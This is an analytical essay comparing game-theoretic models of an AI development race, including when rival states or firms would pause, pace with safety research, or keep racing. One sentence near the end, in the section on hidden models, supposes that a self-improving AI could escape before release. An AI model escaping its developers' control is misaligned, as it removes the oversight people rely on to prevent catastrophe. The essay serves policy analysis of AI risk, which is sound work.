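A symmetric matrix gives both rivals the same four payoffs, so one ordering of those payoffs describes the whole race. But real rivals differ, and if one is ahead or thinks the danger is smaller, the two sides' payoffs can match different games.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* mentions in a footnote the case in which one side is the favourite. Suppose that in that essay's model winning is worth 1, losing −1 and doom −9, and the risk of losing control is 5 per cent. If the favourite would win a mutual race four times in five, P is 0.12 for the favourite and −1.02 for the outsider, while R is 0 for both. The outsider is then in a prisoner's dilemma and would welcome an enforced pause, but the favourite has the payoffs of deadlock and would refuse one. Averaging the two values of P gives −0.45, which would wrongly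 suggest that both sides wanted a pause.

Strength also affects how much trust a pause requires. At a 20 per cent risk both sides have stag hunt payoffs, but the favourite must be at least 56 per cent sure that its rival will pause, and the outsider only 24 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for equals. The favourite needs more assurance because it gives up a better chance of winning. This assumes that nobody builds during the pause. If "hold" means building carefully, the favourite gives up much less, and the outsider may become the more reluctant side.

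### A leader, a laggard and four worlds

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel and colleagues model a race of this second kind between two states. A state gets 1 for a safe win and 1 − W for a safe loss, in which the rival wins and keeps control of its artificial superintelligence (ASI). W is the winner's advantage, and at W = 1 the loser gets nothing. If the winner loses control of its ASI, both states get −C, so C measures the harm of catastrophe relative to the value of a safe win.

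A state that pauses and wins always keeps control. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, but racing also makes it faster. If both move at the same pace, the leader wins with probability

1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

where Δ is the capability gap and σ is technological uncertainty. With σ at 0.1, a state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by about 4.5. Between equals, that raises its chance from 50 to 82 per cent.

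Depending on these quantities, the race falls into one of four "worlds":

| World | Stable outcome |
|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race |
| Trust | Both pause, or both race |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause |

Trust is another name for the stag hunt. Preemption includes the prisoner's dilemma, but it also covers races in which only one state would leave a mutual pause and the other would race in response.

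Let q be the chance that a state's rival would win if both moved at the same pace. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formulas reduce to two thresholds that determine which world applies. A state pauses against a rival that pauses if C is at least 5.18q − 1, and against a rival that races if C is at least 19.73q − 1.

| State | q | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
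| Either state at parity | 50% | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Leader, with a gap of 0.2 | 12% | At any C | C above 1.35 |
| Laggard, with a gap of 0.2 | 88% | C above 3.56 | C above 16.4 |

When the rivals are evenly matched, the game is a prisoner's dilemma until C reaches about 1.6. It is then a stag hunt until C reaches about 8.9, and the trust required for restraint falls from 79 per cent at C = 2 to 20 per cent at C = 5. Above 8.9, mutual restraint is the only equilibrium.

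A gap of 0.2 changes the sequence. When C is below 1.35, both states race, although the leader would pause if the laggard did. Between 1.35 and 3.56, the leader pauses and the laggard races, which is Subversion. Above 3.56, both pause. The laggard would still race against a racing leader until C reached 16.4, but the leader prefers to pause, so the laggard's fear that the leader will race no longer matters.

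When the states are unequal, catastrophe has to be more than twice as bad before both will pause, but once it is, neither needs to trust the other. The stag hunt disappears when the gap exceeds about 0.13, the point at which the leader would win an even-paced contest four times in five.

At C = 2, subversion is rational for the leader, which gets 0.51 by pausing while the laggard races and only 0.45 by racing too. If the leader pauses, its head start still gives it a 62 per cent chance of winning, and a win at that pace is safe. The laggard would have only a 12 per cent chance if it also paused. Racing raises that to 38 per cent, and since a safe defeat is worth nothing to the laggard, racing is worth the risk.

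Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar pattern among firms, in which the follower always races and the leader stops at a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle. In their model, only the most advanced system creates danger, so the follower adds none until it overtakes the leader. For Roussel and colleagues, by contrast, all the danger in Subversion comes from the laggard. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of when states deploy risky technology, reaches a more hopeful result, that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not deploy the technology unless it catches up with the leader.

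The leader could also compensate the laggard for holding. At C = 2, the laggard gains about 0.09 by leaving a mutual pause and the leader loses 0.37, so a transfer of 0.1 to the laggard would leave both better off. *The IAEA Solution* describes this kind of bargain, in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. Such a pact can be self-enforcing, though when the rewards of being first are high, its success depends on how far apart the rivals are. The transfer also has to preserve the gap between them, because if the leader shared knowledge that helped the laggard catch up, the two could return to the stag hunt, where each needs to trust the other.

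### What the model calls a pause

Roussel and colleagues present their result as a case for a moratorium on superintelligence. But in their model the two states' chances of winning add up to one even when both pause, so one of them always builds superintelligence, and does so safely if both pause. At parity, R, each state's payoff when both pause, is therefore 0.5, half the value of a safe win.

Suppose instead that nobody builds during a pause, and that the pause is worth 0, the same as a safe loss. A state that races alone then wins for certain, and T is 0.85 − 0.15C. Mutual restraint becomes stable only when C exceeds 5.7, compared with 1.6 in the original version. Subversion also disappears, because a leader that has stopped work no longer has a 62 per cent chance of winning and so would respond to a racing laggard by racing too, however large C was.

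In the formulas, σ measures how far luck decides the winner. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but the formulas assume that someone always succeeds. More luck favors a pause, because speed then does less to improve a rival's chance of winning. At parity, raising σ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the two thresholds from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2. A smaller winner's advantage also favors a pause, with thresholds of about 0.8 and 5.9 at W = 0.7.

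### Where does 15 per cent come from?

Roussel and colleagues take the 15 per cent risk from surveys of AI researchers. In the survey that Aarne and Petrie used, the median was 5 per cent, but between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of extremely bad outcomes. In an older survey, the combined chance of bad and extremely bad outcomes was 31 per cent. The 15 per cent figure matches none of these results and is a judgment somewhere between them. Moreover, the researchers estimated how AI might turn out, whereas the model requires an estimate of how much riskier a race is than a pause. That difference is smaller than the total risk if careful development is also risky.

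In the formulas, the figure sets both the chance of catastrophe and how much speed a racer gains by neglecting safety. Separating these two roles changes the results considerably. Each pair of numbers in the table below gives the C at which a pause between equals becomes stable and the C at which it becomes the only equilibrium.

| Risk when racing | Speed gain tied to risk, as in the model | Speed gain kept at its 15% level |
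|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 and 5.2 | 6.8 and 32 |
| 15% | 1.6 and 8.9 | 1.6 and 8.9 |
| 30% | 0.6 and 21 | 0.3 and 3.1 |

In the original version, a higher risk makes a pause easier to keep but also makes it harder for a state to hold back against a racer, because a riskier race is a faster one. That could be true when developers choose to skip tests. But new evidence that a project was more dangerous than anyone had thought does not make anyone faster. The right-hand column fits this case better, and in it both thresholds fall as the risk rises.

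Roussel and colleagues also argue that states are coming to see losing control of AI as a worse outcome than they once did. They cite the open letter of March 2023 calling for a six-month pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, and a statement two months later in which researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In a 2023 poll, 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction. The United States then required developers to share safety test results, 28 countries signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in Britain, and by May 2024 eleven countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes.

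This shows that the subject reached governments, which is less than the argument needs. A single poll can't show a trend, and most of the polling is American, whereas a moratorium also depends on what officials in Beijing believe. Founding a safety institute costs a government little and is compatible with racing. The White House's plan of July 2025, which called winning the race imperative, points the other way. Worry about how likely a catastrophe is also differs from C, which measures how bad it would be. (The Future of Life Institute, which published the letter, employs two of the paper's authors, one of them Aguirre.)

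### What rivals know about each other's strength

The capability gap comes from *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early formal model of an AI race. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its level of safety is its chance of avoiding disaster. A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams.

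If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety equals its gap over the next team divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the gap is 0.2 and the enmity is 0.5. The leader's safety is then 0.4. If the laggard lets the leader win, its expected payoff is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. To overtake, it has to cut its own safety to just under 0.2, which also gives it an expected payoff of about 0.2. The leader is therefore as safe as it can be without giving the laggard a reason to overtake. If the gap shrinks to 0.1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises from 60 to 80 per cent. If the gap is 0.5 or more, the leader can be completely safe.

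In this model, catastrophe is never worse than a bitter enemy's victory, so the model is a special case of the later one, with C = 0. That is why Armstrong and colleagues never find a laggard that pauses out of fear for its own survival.

More surprisingly, they find that knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous. For two teams at maximum enmity, with capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capability, including its own. The chance rises to 33 per cent if each knows only its own and 42 per cent if each knows both. A team that knows it is weak takes risks in the hope that its rival is weaker. When both capabilities are public, even a strong team cuts corners on safety if it can see a rival close behind.

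*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes the assumption that the highest score always wins. It adds a "decisiveness" parameter, m, which measures how reliably a small lead in performance leads to victory and is the inverse of Roussel and colleagues' σ. In an example with high enmity, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. Below that, cutting corners improves the chance of winning too little, even for close rivals, and public knowledge helps by showing weak states that they have no chance. In this example, public knowledge therefore does harm when σ is 0.1 (m = 10) and helps when σ is 0.2 (m = 5).

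We don't know which side of that line AI is on, and the side may change. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the race for the atomic bomb became more decisive over time. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries still published important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer how to proceed, and secrecy and spending grew. The same could happen in AI if self-improvement looks close, and openness that was safe early in the race could become dangerous near the end.

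They also offer historical cases. In the late 1950s, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid build-up. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 intercontinental missiles, while the United States had 40. Their example of public knowledge between close rivals is Sputnik, which everyone could see. The United States launched its own satellite within four months, after a failed attempt. These cases show that beliefs about a rival's strength can start a race. They are weaker evidence about safety, because a country can build more missiles without building them carelessly.

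This complicates the case for inspecting a pause. An inspector who confirms that a laboratory has stopped may also reveal how far it had got, and two states that learn they are level have more reason to rush if the pause fails. A treaty could limit inspectors to reporting whether a state is complying. Distrustful governments may not accept so little information, but they might be safer with it in a highly decisive race.

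### When one side thinks the risk is small

Rivals of equal strength can still disagree about the danger. In an invented example with the earlier payoffs, doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, so the threshold for a stable pause is a 10 per cent risk of losing control. One government, the optimist, estimates the risk at 5 per cent, while the other, the pessimist, estimates it at 30 per cent.

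| | T | R | P | S | Payoffs fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist (5%) | 0.50 | 0 | −0.45 | −1.40 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Pessimist (30%) | −2.00 | 0 | −2.70 | −3.40 | Stag hunt |

The optimist races whatever the pessimist does. The pessimist would hold if it saw at least a 26 per cent chance that the optimist would hold too, but it knows the optimist's view and so expects it to race. Given that, the pessimist gets −2.70 from racing and −3.40 from holding, so it races as well. The only equilibrium is a mutual race, which the pessimist thinks has a 30 per cent chance of ending in doom.

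A pessimist can be driven to race merely by suspecting that its rival is an optimist. Suppose each government knows only its own view, and every pessimist is willing to hold as long as enough others do. Pessimists who put the risk at 30 per cent can hold unless they think the rival is more than 74 per cent likely to be an optimist. If they put the risk at 12 per cent, that threshold falls to 19 per cent. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a related result for firms that fear their rival may be a type that never stops. When that fear is strong enough, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster, even if both firms are willing to stop.

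Emery-Xu and colleagues find the same effect when states choose how careful to be. A state that fears disaster takes less care when facing a less fearful rival than when facing an equally fearful one. They identify the more fearful state with democracy because democracies try harder to avoid casualties in war, but this is weak evidence of how democracies or other governments would treat AI.

The more rivals there are, the more likely it is that at least one is an optimist. If each developer has an independent one-in-five chance of being one, the probability is 36 per cent with two developers and 67 per cent with five. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* connects this with the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome for everyone. That actor may well be the one that has most underestimated the danger, even if the developers' estimates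 are right on average. The paper cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of those projects could never have reached the frontier, so many fewer matter for a pause.

### A cautious rival who would yield

The pessimist joins the race because it thinks a second racer adds nothing to the danger. If it believed otherwise, it might stay out. The table below shows how three cautious governments would respond to an optimist that is certain to race.

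| Estimated risk of losing control | T | R | P | S | Payoffs fit | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% with one racer or two | −2.00 | 0 | −2.70 | −3.40 | Stag hunt | Races |
| 8% with one, 20% with two | 0.20 | 0 | −1.80 | −1.64 | Chicken | Holds |
| 30% with one, 40% with two | −2.00 | 0 | −3.60 | −3.40 | Harmony | Holds |

The government in the middle row is less worried about a single project than the government in the row above, and it would race if it could do so alone. But it holds back when the optimist races, while the more worried government races too. Each government's response depends on how much danger it thinks it would add by joining, which an overall estimate of doom doesn't measure.

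Yielding doesn't save the pause, but if the cautious government is right about the added danger, it makes even the optimist safer.

### Whose beliefs a pause must change

In the first example, making the pessimist more afraid achieves nothing, because it would join the race even at an estimate of 50 per cent. It would stop only if it had reason to expect the optimist to hold. For that, the optimist has to raise its own estimate of the danger well above 10 per cent, since at an estimate just above that threshold it would hold only if it were nearly sure that the pessimist would too. The pessimist then has to learn of this change, or it will keep racing against a rival that would now prefer to stop.

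Warnings tend to come from people who are already worried, and their own side tends to hear them first. A government may also suspect that alarming results from a rival's laboratory are meant to slow it down. A pause is therefore more likely to come from evidence that both sides can reproduce than from stronger evidence that only one side believes.

Warnings about the risk can backfire even when people believe them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* cites Growiec and Prettner's finding that as existential risk rises, individuals become more impatient and invest less in reducing it. An official who thinks disaster is probable anyway may care less about a safe project that would take ten years.

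The two governments could also make a deal without agreeing about the danger. The optimist would gain 0.5 by racing against a pessimist who holds. By its own estimate, the pessimist loses 2.7 in a mutual race, so it could pay the optimist 0.6 to hold and still be far better off than if both raced. The optimist would accept, since 0.6 is more than it would gain by racing. Such a deal works only if the pessimist can check that the optimist is holding, and the prospect of being paid gives every government a reason to sound less worried than it is.

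Governments are also made up of people with different beliefs and interests. Roussel and colleagues admit that their model leaves out politics within each country, such as a ruling party's need to win the next election. A worried public can influence a government through elections, but only where officials have to face voters and only if voters care more about this risk than about other issues. In the example, the outcome depends on the beliefs of whoever can order the optimist's project to stop, and that may be a handful of people who have staked their careers on its success.

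## When the race is played over time

In a one-shot game, neither player learns the other's move in time to respond. Real rivals race for years, so each can watch the other and resume racing if the other breaks a pause. Fear of that response can sustain a pause that would fail in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

Take the payoffs from RAND's one-shot model at a shared cost of 1, where T, R, P and S are 7, 6, 5 and 3. Suppose two countries played that game every year with no end in sight. Racing alone would bring a country 1 more this year. If the rival then raced for good, it would bring 1 less in every later year. A country that cared enough about the future would hold. But if both knew which year was the last, both would race in that year, since nobody could respond. Restraint in the year before would then protect nothing, so both would race in that year too, and so on back to the start.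 (A stag hunt doesn't unravel in this way, because both holding is an equilibrium even in the last year.)

The race to AGI fits neither case. Abraham and colleagues point out that AGI arrives only once, and their game ends when it does. Nobody knows in advance which round will be the last, but a country that breaks a pause and wins in the same round never faces a response.

### RAND's repeated race

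In the repeated version of RAND's model, each country chooses to hold or race in every round. With probability p, the round ends without AGI, and both countries collect an interim return from the AI they have built so far. Otherwise, AGI arrives and they receive the payoffs of the one-shot game. The interim return is C for each country when both hold, and F for a country that races alone.

Suppose first that each country chooses one pace and keeps it until AGI arrives. On average, the countries collect interim returns for p/(1 − p) rounds, which is nine rounds at p = 0.9 and one round at p = 0.5. With A at 10, B at 2, x at 0.25 and c at 1, a country whose rival holds can expect 6 from AGI if it holds and 7 if it races. Holding is the better choice only if its higher interim returns make up the missing 1. In general, a pause is stable if

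C − F > ((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c)

The last factor equals T − R in the one-shot game, so it is positive in a prisoner's dilemma and negative in a stag hunt. At c = 1 the factor is 1, so a pause is stable only if holding earns at least 0.11 more per round than racing alone when p is 0.9, and at least 1 more when p is 0.5. At c = 3 the factor is −1, so a pause is stable even if racing alone earns more in the meantime, by up to 0.11 per round when p is 0.9 and up to 1 when p is 0.5.

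As AGI gets closer, a pause becomes harder to keep in a prisoner's dilemma and easier to keep in a stag hunt. With fewer rounds left before AGI, the interim returns matter less, and the countries' choices depend more on the payoffs of the one-shot game. People who expect rivals to stop racing at the last moment assume that the danger already outweighs the advantage of racing alone. If it doesn't, a pause is most likely to break at the last moment.

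Racing probably earns more in the meantime, because a faster developer has better products to sell. At c = 1, countries that can't respond to each other would therefore pause only if someone paid them for restraint, perhaps through subsidies or customers who prefer a cautious supplier. The payment per round rises as AGI approaches, although the expected total stays at 1. At c = 3, if a country racing alone earned an extra 0.5 per round, that would rule out a pause at p = 0.9 but not at p = 0.5. Countries in a stag hunt could therefore race while AGI is distant and be able to pause only when it is closer.

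Both countries racing is still an equilibrium, so it is possible but not necessarily likely that both will hold. Suppose racing earns 0.05 more per round than holding, whatever the rival does. At c = 3, the trust a country needs in its rival before it will hold falls from 82 per cent at p = 0.9 to 68 per cent at p = 0.5, close to the 67 per cent needed in the one-shot game. A country that was only 60 per cent sure its rival would cooperate would race in either case.

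The contrast also depends on A, B, x and c staying the same as AGI approaches, and they may not. If self-improvement makes a head start more valuable, the slower country's chance of winning might fall from 0.25 to 0.1. The advantage of racing alone would then rise from 2 to 3.2, and the stag hunt at c = 3 would become a prisoner's dilemma at the point when AGI's nearness was supposed to help. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that p could change as research accumulates. They assume that p is the same whether the countries race or hold, so in their model a pause makes AGI safer without delaying it.

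### What the rival's response adds

In their next version, each country can respond. Both hold until one races, and then both race until AGI arrives. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger.

If we ignore the interim returns for now and take c = 1, the calculation is the same as the earlier one for a rival who might notice and join in, with p in place of q. Breaking the pause is worth 7 − 2p and keeping it is worth 6, so breaking it is better only if AGI is more than 50 per cent likely to arrive before the rival responds.

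The table below includes the interim returns again. It shows the most that racing alone can earn per round, relative to holding, before a pause stops being stable. A negative number means that holding must earn more than racing alone for the pause to be stable. For simplicity, a mutual race is assumed to earn the same interim return as mutual restraint.

| Shared cost | Can the rival respond? | p = 0.9 | p = 0.5 |
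|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | No | −0.11 | −1 |
| c = 1 | Yes | 0.89 | 0 |
| c = 3 | No | 0.11 | 1 |
| c = 3 | Yes | 3.11 | 4 |

A pause is easier to keep in both games when a response is possible, but the numbers still fall as AGI approaches at c = 1 and rise at c = 3.

If a mutual race is profitable while it lasts, the threat to start one deters less. Suppose that at c = 1 a racing country earns 0.1 more per round than it would under mutual restraint, whether it races alone or not. Breaking the pause is then worth 6.1 if AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, 5.8 if the chance is 20 per cent, and 6.1 if it is 50 per cent. Keeping the pause is worth 6, so it survives only at 20 per cent. When AGI is far off, the countries expect many profitable rounds of racing and have little fear of how the race will end, and when it is very near, they have too little time to respond.

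A round in this model lasts as long as a country needs to notice a breach and change its own pace, so faster inspection shortens the round. If AGI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving within a year and inspections are annual, a country at c = 1 is indifferent between keeping the pause and breaking it, before counting interim returns. With quarterly inspections, the chance per round falls to 16 per cent and a breach is worth only 5.3.

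The threatened response also has to be believable. After a breach, both countries would be better off returning to the pause than racing until AGI arrives, and a country that expects quick forgiveness has little to fear from breaking the pause. But the punishment need not be permanent. At p = 0.9 and c = 1, with equal interim returns, one round of mutual racing followed by a return to the pause would leave the country that broke it very slightly better off than if it had kept to the pause, and two rounds would leave it worse off. Carrying out the threat would still be dangerous, because AGI could arrive during those two rounds, while both countries were cutting corners.

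### When the time to respond runs out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* starts at the point where these threats no longer work and the only decision left is whether to deploy. Its argument that a shared danger cancels out assumes that both sides are equally able to control the AI. Tan also considers the case where each developer believes it is the safer one, and finds that the danger then pushes them toward deploying.

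In the earlier example, the leader had an 80 per cent chance of keeping control, deployment cost 1 and disaster cost 9. Deploying beat following for any prize above 1.25. If the leader thinks its rival would keep control only 70 per cent of the time, letting the rival go first raises the risk of disaster by 10 percentage points. Avoiding that extra risk is worth 0.9, which Tan's paper calls the "saviour premium". Deployment now beats following for any prize above 0.125. If disaster costs 90, the premium is 9, and the leader would deploy even an AI that was worth nothing. The developers who fear disaster most would then have the strongest reason to hurry. Two rivals can each think the other is less likely to keep control, although at most one of them can be right.

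Tan also predicts that "warning shots", accidents that fall short of ending humanity, will not slow the race because the winner still takes everything. That follows if only the last decision remains. With more time left, an accident could persuade both countries that c is 3 rather than 1, which would turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Abraham and colleagues mention that minor accidents caused by haste could also provoke a public backlash that stalls development and reduces the first mover's advantage.

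### Keeping pace with safety

RAND's model has a single prize and two speeds. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh drop the single prize and let two firms change speed at any moment. Each firm's speed ranges from 0 (a pause) to 1 (the fastest it can go), and its capability is its total past progress.

Safety also advances, at a constant speed g between 0 and 1, and sets a threshold, the level of capability that people know how to handle. While both firms stay at or below the threshold, there is no risk. Once the more capable firm passes it, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. Only the leader's capability affects this risk, which may grow as the leader moves further ahead of safety. The risk persists during a pause until safety catches up.

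Before any disaster, a firm's profits grow at rate α when its own capability advances at full speed, and shrink at rate β when its rival's capability does. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow when they advance together. The firms care only about profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that a firm that also cared about harm to society would be easier to restrain.

They compare two strategies, racing and pacing. A racing firm always goes at full speed. Under pacing, two firms that are level at the threshold both advance at speed g, in step with safety. If one falls behind, it races to catch up, while the leader picks the best moment to stop and wait.

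Two cutoffs determine which strategy can be an equilibrium. The first is (1 − g)(α − β), which is how much faster two level firms' profits grow if both race instead of pacing. If the risk of disaster is lower than this, both are better off racing. The second is (1 − g)α, the growth a firm gives up by slowing to the pace of safety when it is ahead of a rival that always races. Slowing down avoids all risk until the rival catches up, so if the risk is higher than this second cutoff, slowing down is worth it and racing in every situation is no longer an equilibrium.

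| | Only racing | Racing and pacing | Only pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk, in general | Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Between the two cutoffs | Above (1 − g)α |
| α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 | Below 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | Above 1 |
| α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.9 | Below 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.2 | Above 0.2 |

The cutoffs are rates per unit of time. If the unit is a decade, they correspond to a yearly risk of disaster of about 5 and 10 per cent at g = 0.5, and about 1 and 2 per cent at g = 0.9. When the risk grows with the distance from safety, Fudenberg and Koh apply the cutoffs to an "effective hazard", the constant risk that would make racing equally valuable.

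Faster progress on safety therefore helps by reducing the growth that firms give up when they pace. It also makes the race a little less dangerous, which by itself would encourage racing, but the first effect is at least as strong. At a constant risk of 0.3, raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 moves the firms from a regime where only racing is an equilibrium to one where only pacing is.

In the model, g is fixed whatever the firms do. If safety researchers need to work on the most advanced systems, as some supporters of racing argue, g could fall when the firms slow down, which would make pacing harder to sustain. If the firms moved staff from capability to safety, g could rise.

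### Which one-shot games do the regimes resemble?

The equilibria of the three regimes resemble those of deadlock, a stag hunt and harmony. Below the lower cutoff, both firms end up racing, but the game is not a prisoner's dilemma because both prefer a mutual race to mutual pacing.

The model matches the other two games less closely because its firms can respond to each other immediately. To see how much this matters, suppose instead that two firms start level at the threshold and each must choose permanently between speed g and full speed. Fudenberg and Koh don't make this calculation, but their profit formula gives the payoffs. The table uses a constant risk, α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3 (about 30 per cent a year if the unit is a decade).

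| Risk | T | R | P | S | If speeds can't change | If firms can respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.30 | Deadlock | Only racing |
| 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.26 | Prisoner's dilemma | Racing and pacing |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.22 | Stag hunt | Only pacing |

The game changes at exactly the two cutoffs, 0.5 and 1. In the middle row, a firm would gain by racing if its rival could never respond, since T exceeds R. The pause there holds only because of how the rival would respond. Observers could reasonably describe the same firms as playing a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, depending on whether they count that response in the payoffs.

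Pacing isn't dominant in the last row, so the game isn't true harmony. P is still higher than S, because a firm that is level with a racing rival doesn't make itself safer by slowing down when the rival's speed determines the danger. Racing in every situation fails as an equilibrium only because a firm that got ahead would want to slow down. The theorem also covers only two particular strategies, so it doesn't show that every other equilibrium leads to pacing.

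Pacing also depends on where the firms start. If they are already well ahead of safety, pacing means waiting with flat profits while the danger continues. If one unit of time is a decade, two evenly matched firms facing a risk of 0.8 would wait only if safety could catch up within about a year. At a risk of 1.5, the limit is a little over two years. If the gap is larger, they keep racing because their chance of surviving the wait is too low to justify the lost growth. A pause that would have held at the threshold can therefore fail if the firms start it too late.

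### The threat of renewed racing

Fudenberg and Koh also examine strategies that depend on everything the firms have done, such as a grim trigger, under which both firms pace until one departs from the plan, then both race forever. Here they use more general profit functions and assume that the risk never exceeds (1 − g)α. Under these assumptions, permanent pacing is an equilibrium if and only if both firms prefer it to a mutual race at the start and at every capability level they will later reach.

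The threat is credible because, at these levels of risk, racing is the best reply to a rival who races. The threat also requires no treaty or outside enforcer. In the middle row of the table, a firm would prefer to race alone, for a payoff of 0.43. But if the rival responds immediately, the firm gets 0.36 from a mutual race, less than the 0.40 it would get from pacing.

The condition about later levels of capability is demanding. The firms can't sustain pacing forever if both know that racing will eventually become the better option, perhaps because self-improvement will make each step much more profitable. They might still pace for a while, which the theorem doesn't cover.

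Future threats can also support arrangements that are less safe than pacing. When profits grow fast enough to outweigh both the risk and the firms' impatience, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which the firms take turns at risky development and both earn more than they would by pacing. Cooperation between the firms can therefore be unsafe, because they agree on what is best for their profits and leave out the risk to everyone else.

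Some protection doesn't depend on threats. A disaster would end both firms' profits, so a firm that pauses can rely to some extent on its rival's wish to survive. Fudenberg and Koh use this to derive an upper limit, valid in every equilibrium, on the probability of disaster by any given date. The result requires that safety advance at more than half the firms' top speed and that the firms discount the future at a rate above α.

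Fudenberg and Koh's model differs from RAND's mainly in what winning means. A lead brings higher profits, but the rival can still respond, however far ahead the leader is. If self-improvement gave one firm a decisive advantage, the rival's threat to race would no longer deter it, and a firm close to that point would have much less to fear from breaking the pause. Their result is therefore more convincing for companies that compete for customers over many years than for states that expect a single winner.

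### Models that rivals can't see

The threat of retaliation can deter a firm from racing only if its rival would find out. In another version of the model, a firm's newest AI stays hidden inside the company for a fixed time before release. Below the lower cutoff, no pause is possible, however short the delay. In the middle regime, pacing is an equilibrium as long as the delay isn't too long. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can be an equilibrium with any delay, because a firm doesn't benefit from racing alone even if nobody responds.

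With the numbers used above and a risk of 0.8, the longest tolerable delay in detection is about three and a half years if the unit of time is a decade. At a risk of 0.6, it is less than a year. If profits, risks and discounting all moved ten times as fast, the three and a half years would shrink to about four months, so faster AI development requires faster detection.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example by admitting outside evaluators. But in their model a hidden system is harmless until the firm releases it. A self-improving AI could escape before its release, so secrecy is probably more dangerous than it is in the model.

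### If stopping is permanent

*Racing to Ruin*, the companion paper from July 2026, studies firms that can't start again once they stop. Risk comes from building more capable systems and disappears when both firms have stopped. If each firm can see at once when the other stops, every equilibrium ends the race by the point where the gain in profits from further development no longer exceeds the risk. A firm that stops at that point knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

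If firms are slow to notice that a rival has stopped, the first to stop loses ground while the other races on, and the danger continues in the meantime. In one of the paper's examples, with rates per year, an endless race becomes an equilibrium when the average delay exceeds 15 years. That limit is generous, but the example assumes a risk so high that racing for one year has a 63 per cent chance of ending in disaster. With shorter delays, the firms stop, though each would rather stop second.

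The wish to stop second creates a problem when firms fear that a rival may be of the type that never stops, as Fudenberg and Koh also suppose. In the same example, suppose each firm thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that its rival is willing to stop at all. With an average delay of two years, it is an equilibrium for both willing firms to stop at once. If the delay shortens to 15 months, that equilibrium disappears, and in every remaining one the race never ends. Once the delay falls below about ten months, stopping first becomes worthwhile and firms can again end the race.

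When a firm can quickly learn whether its rival has stopped, it loses little by waiting to find out. A firm that would have stopped on an agreed date now prefers to keep going until it has proof that its rival has stopped, and if both firms do this, neither ever gets the proof. Better monitoring can therefore undermine a pause when trust is low, unless it is fast enough to reward the firm that stops first. An agreement could avoid part of the problem by having inspectors confirm that both firms are ready before either one stops.

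Real developers can restart after stopping, so the race is no longer guaranteed to end by a definite point. According to Fudenberg and Koh, threats to resume could sustain a race past that point or support an agreement to stop well before it. Rivals still have to settle on one of the possible outcomes.

The danger may also persist after development stops, as it does in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In *Racing to Ruin*'s model of that case, firms stop when the gain from further development falls below the increase in risk divided by the sum of the discount rate and the existing risk. Suppose one more year of development would raise profits by 10 per cent and the annual risk by 2 percentage points, and the discount rate is 5 per cent. If the existing risk is 5 per cent a year, the ratio is 0.02/0.10, or 20 per cent, and the firms stop. If it is 25 per cent, the ratio is about 7 per cent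 and they continue. Firms that already face a high risk have less of a future to protect, so a higher existing risk makes restraint less likely, the opposite of what happens in RAND's model when c rises.

### Knowing where the threshold is

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, both firms always know exactly where the safety threshold is. Research on climate treaties suggests that this assumption matters greatly. In *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes*, Barrett (2012) found that countries can easily coordinate to stay below a catastrophic threshold if they know where it is and avoiding catastrophe is worth much more than it costs. This held even when they were uncertain how bad the catastrophe would be, but coordination typically collapsed when they were uncertain where the threshold was.

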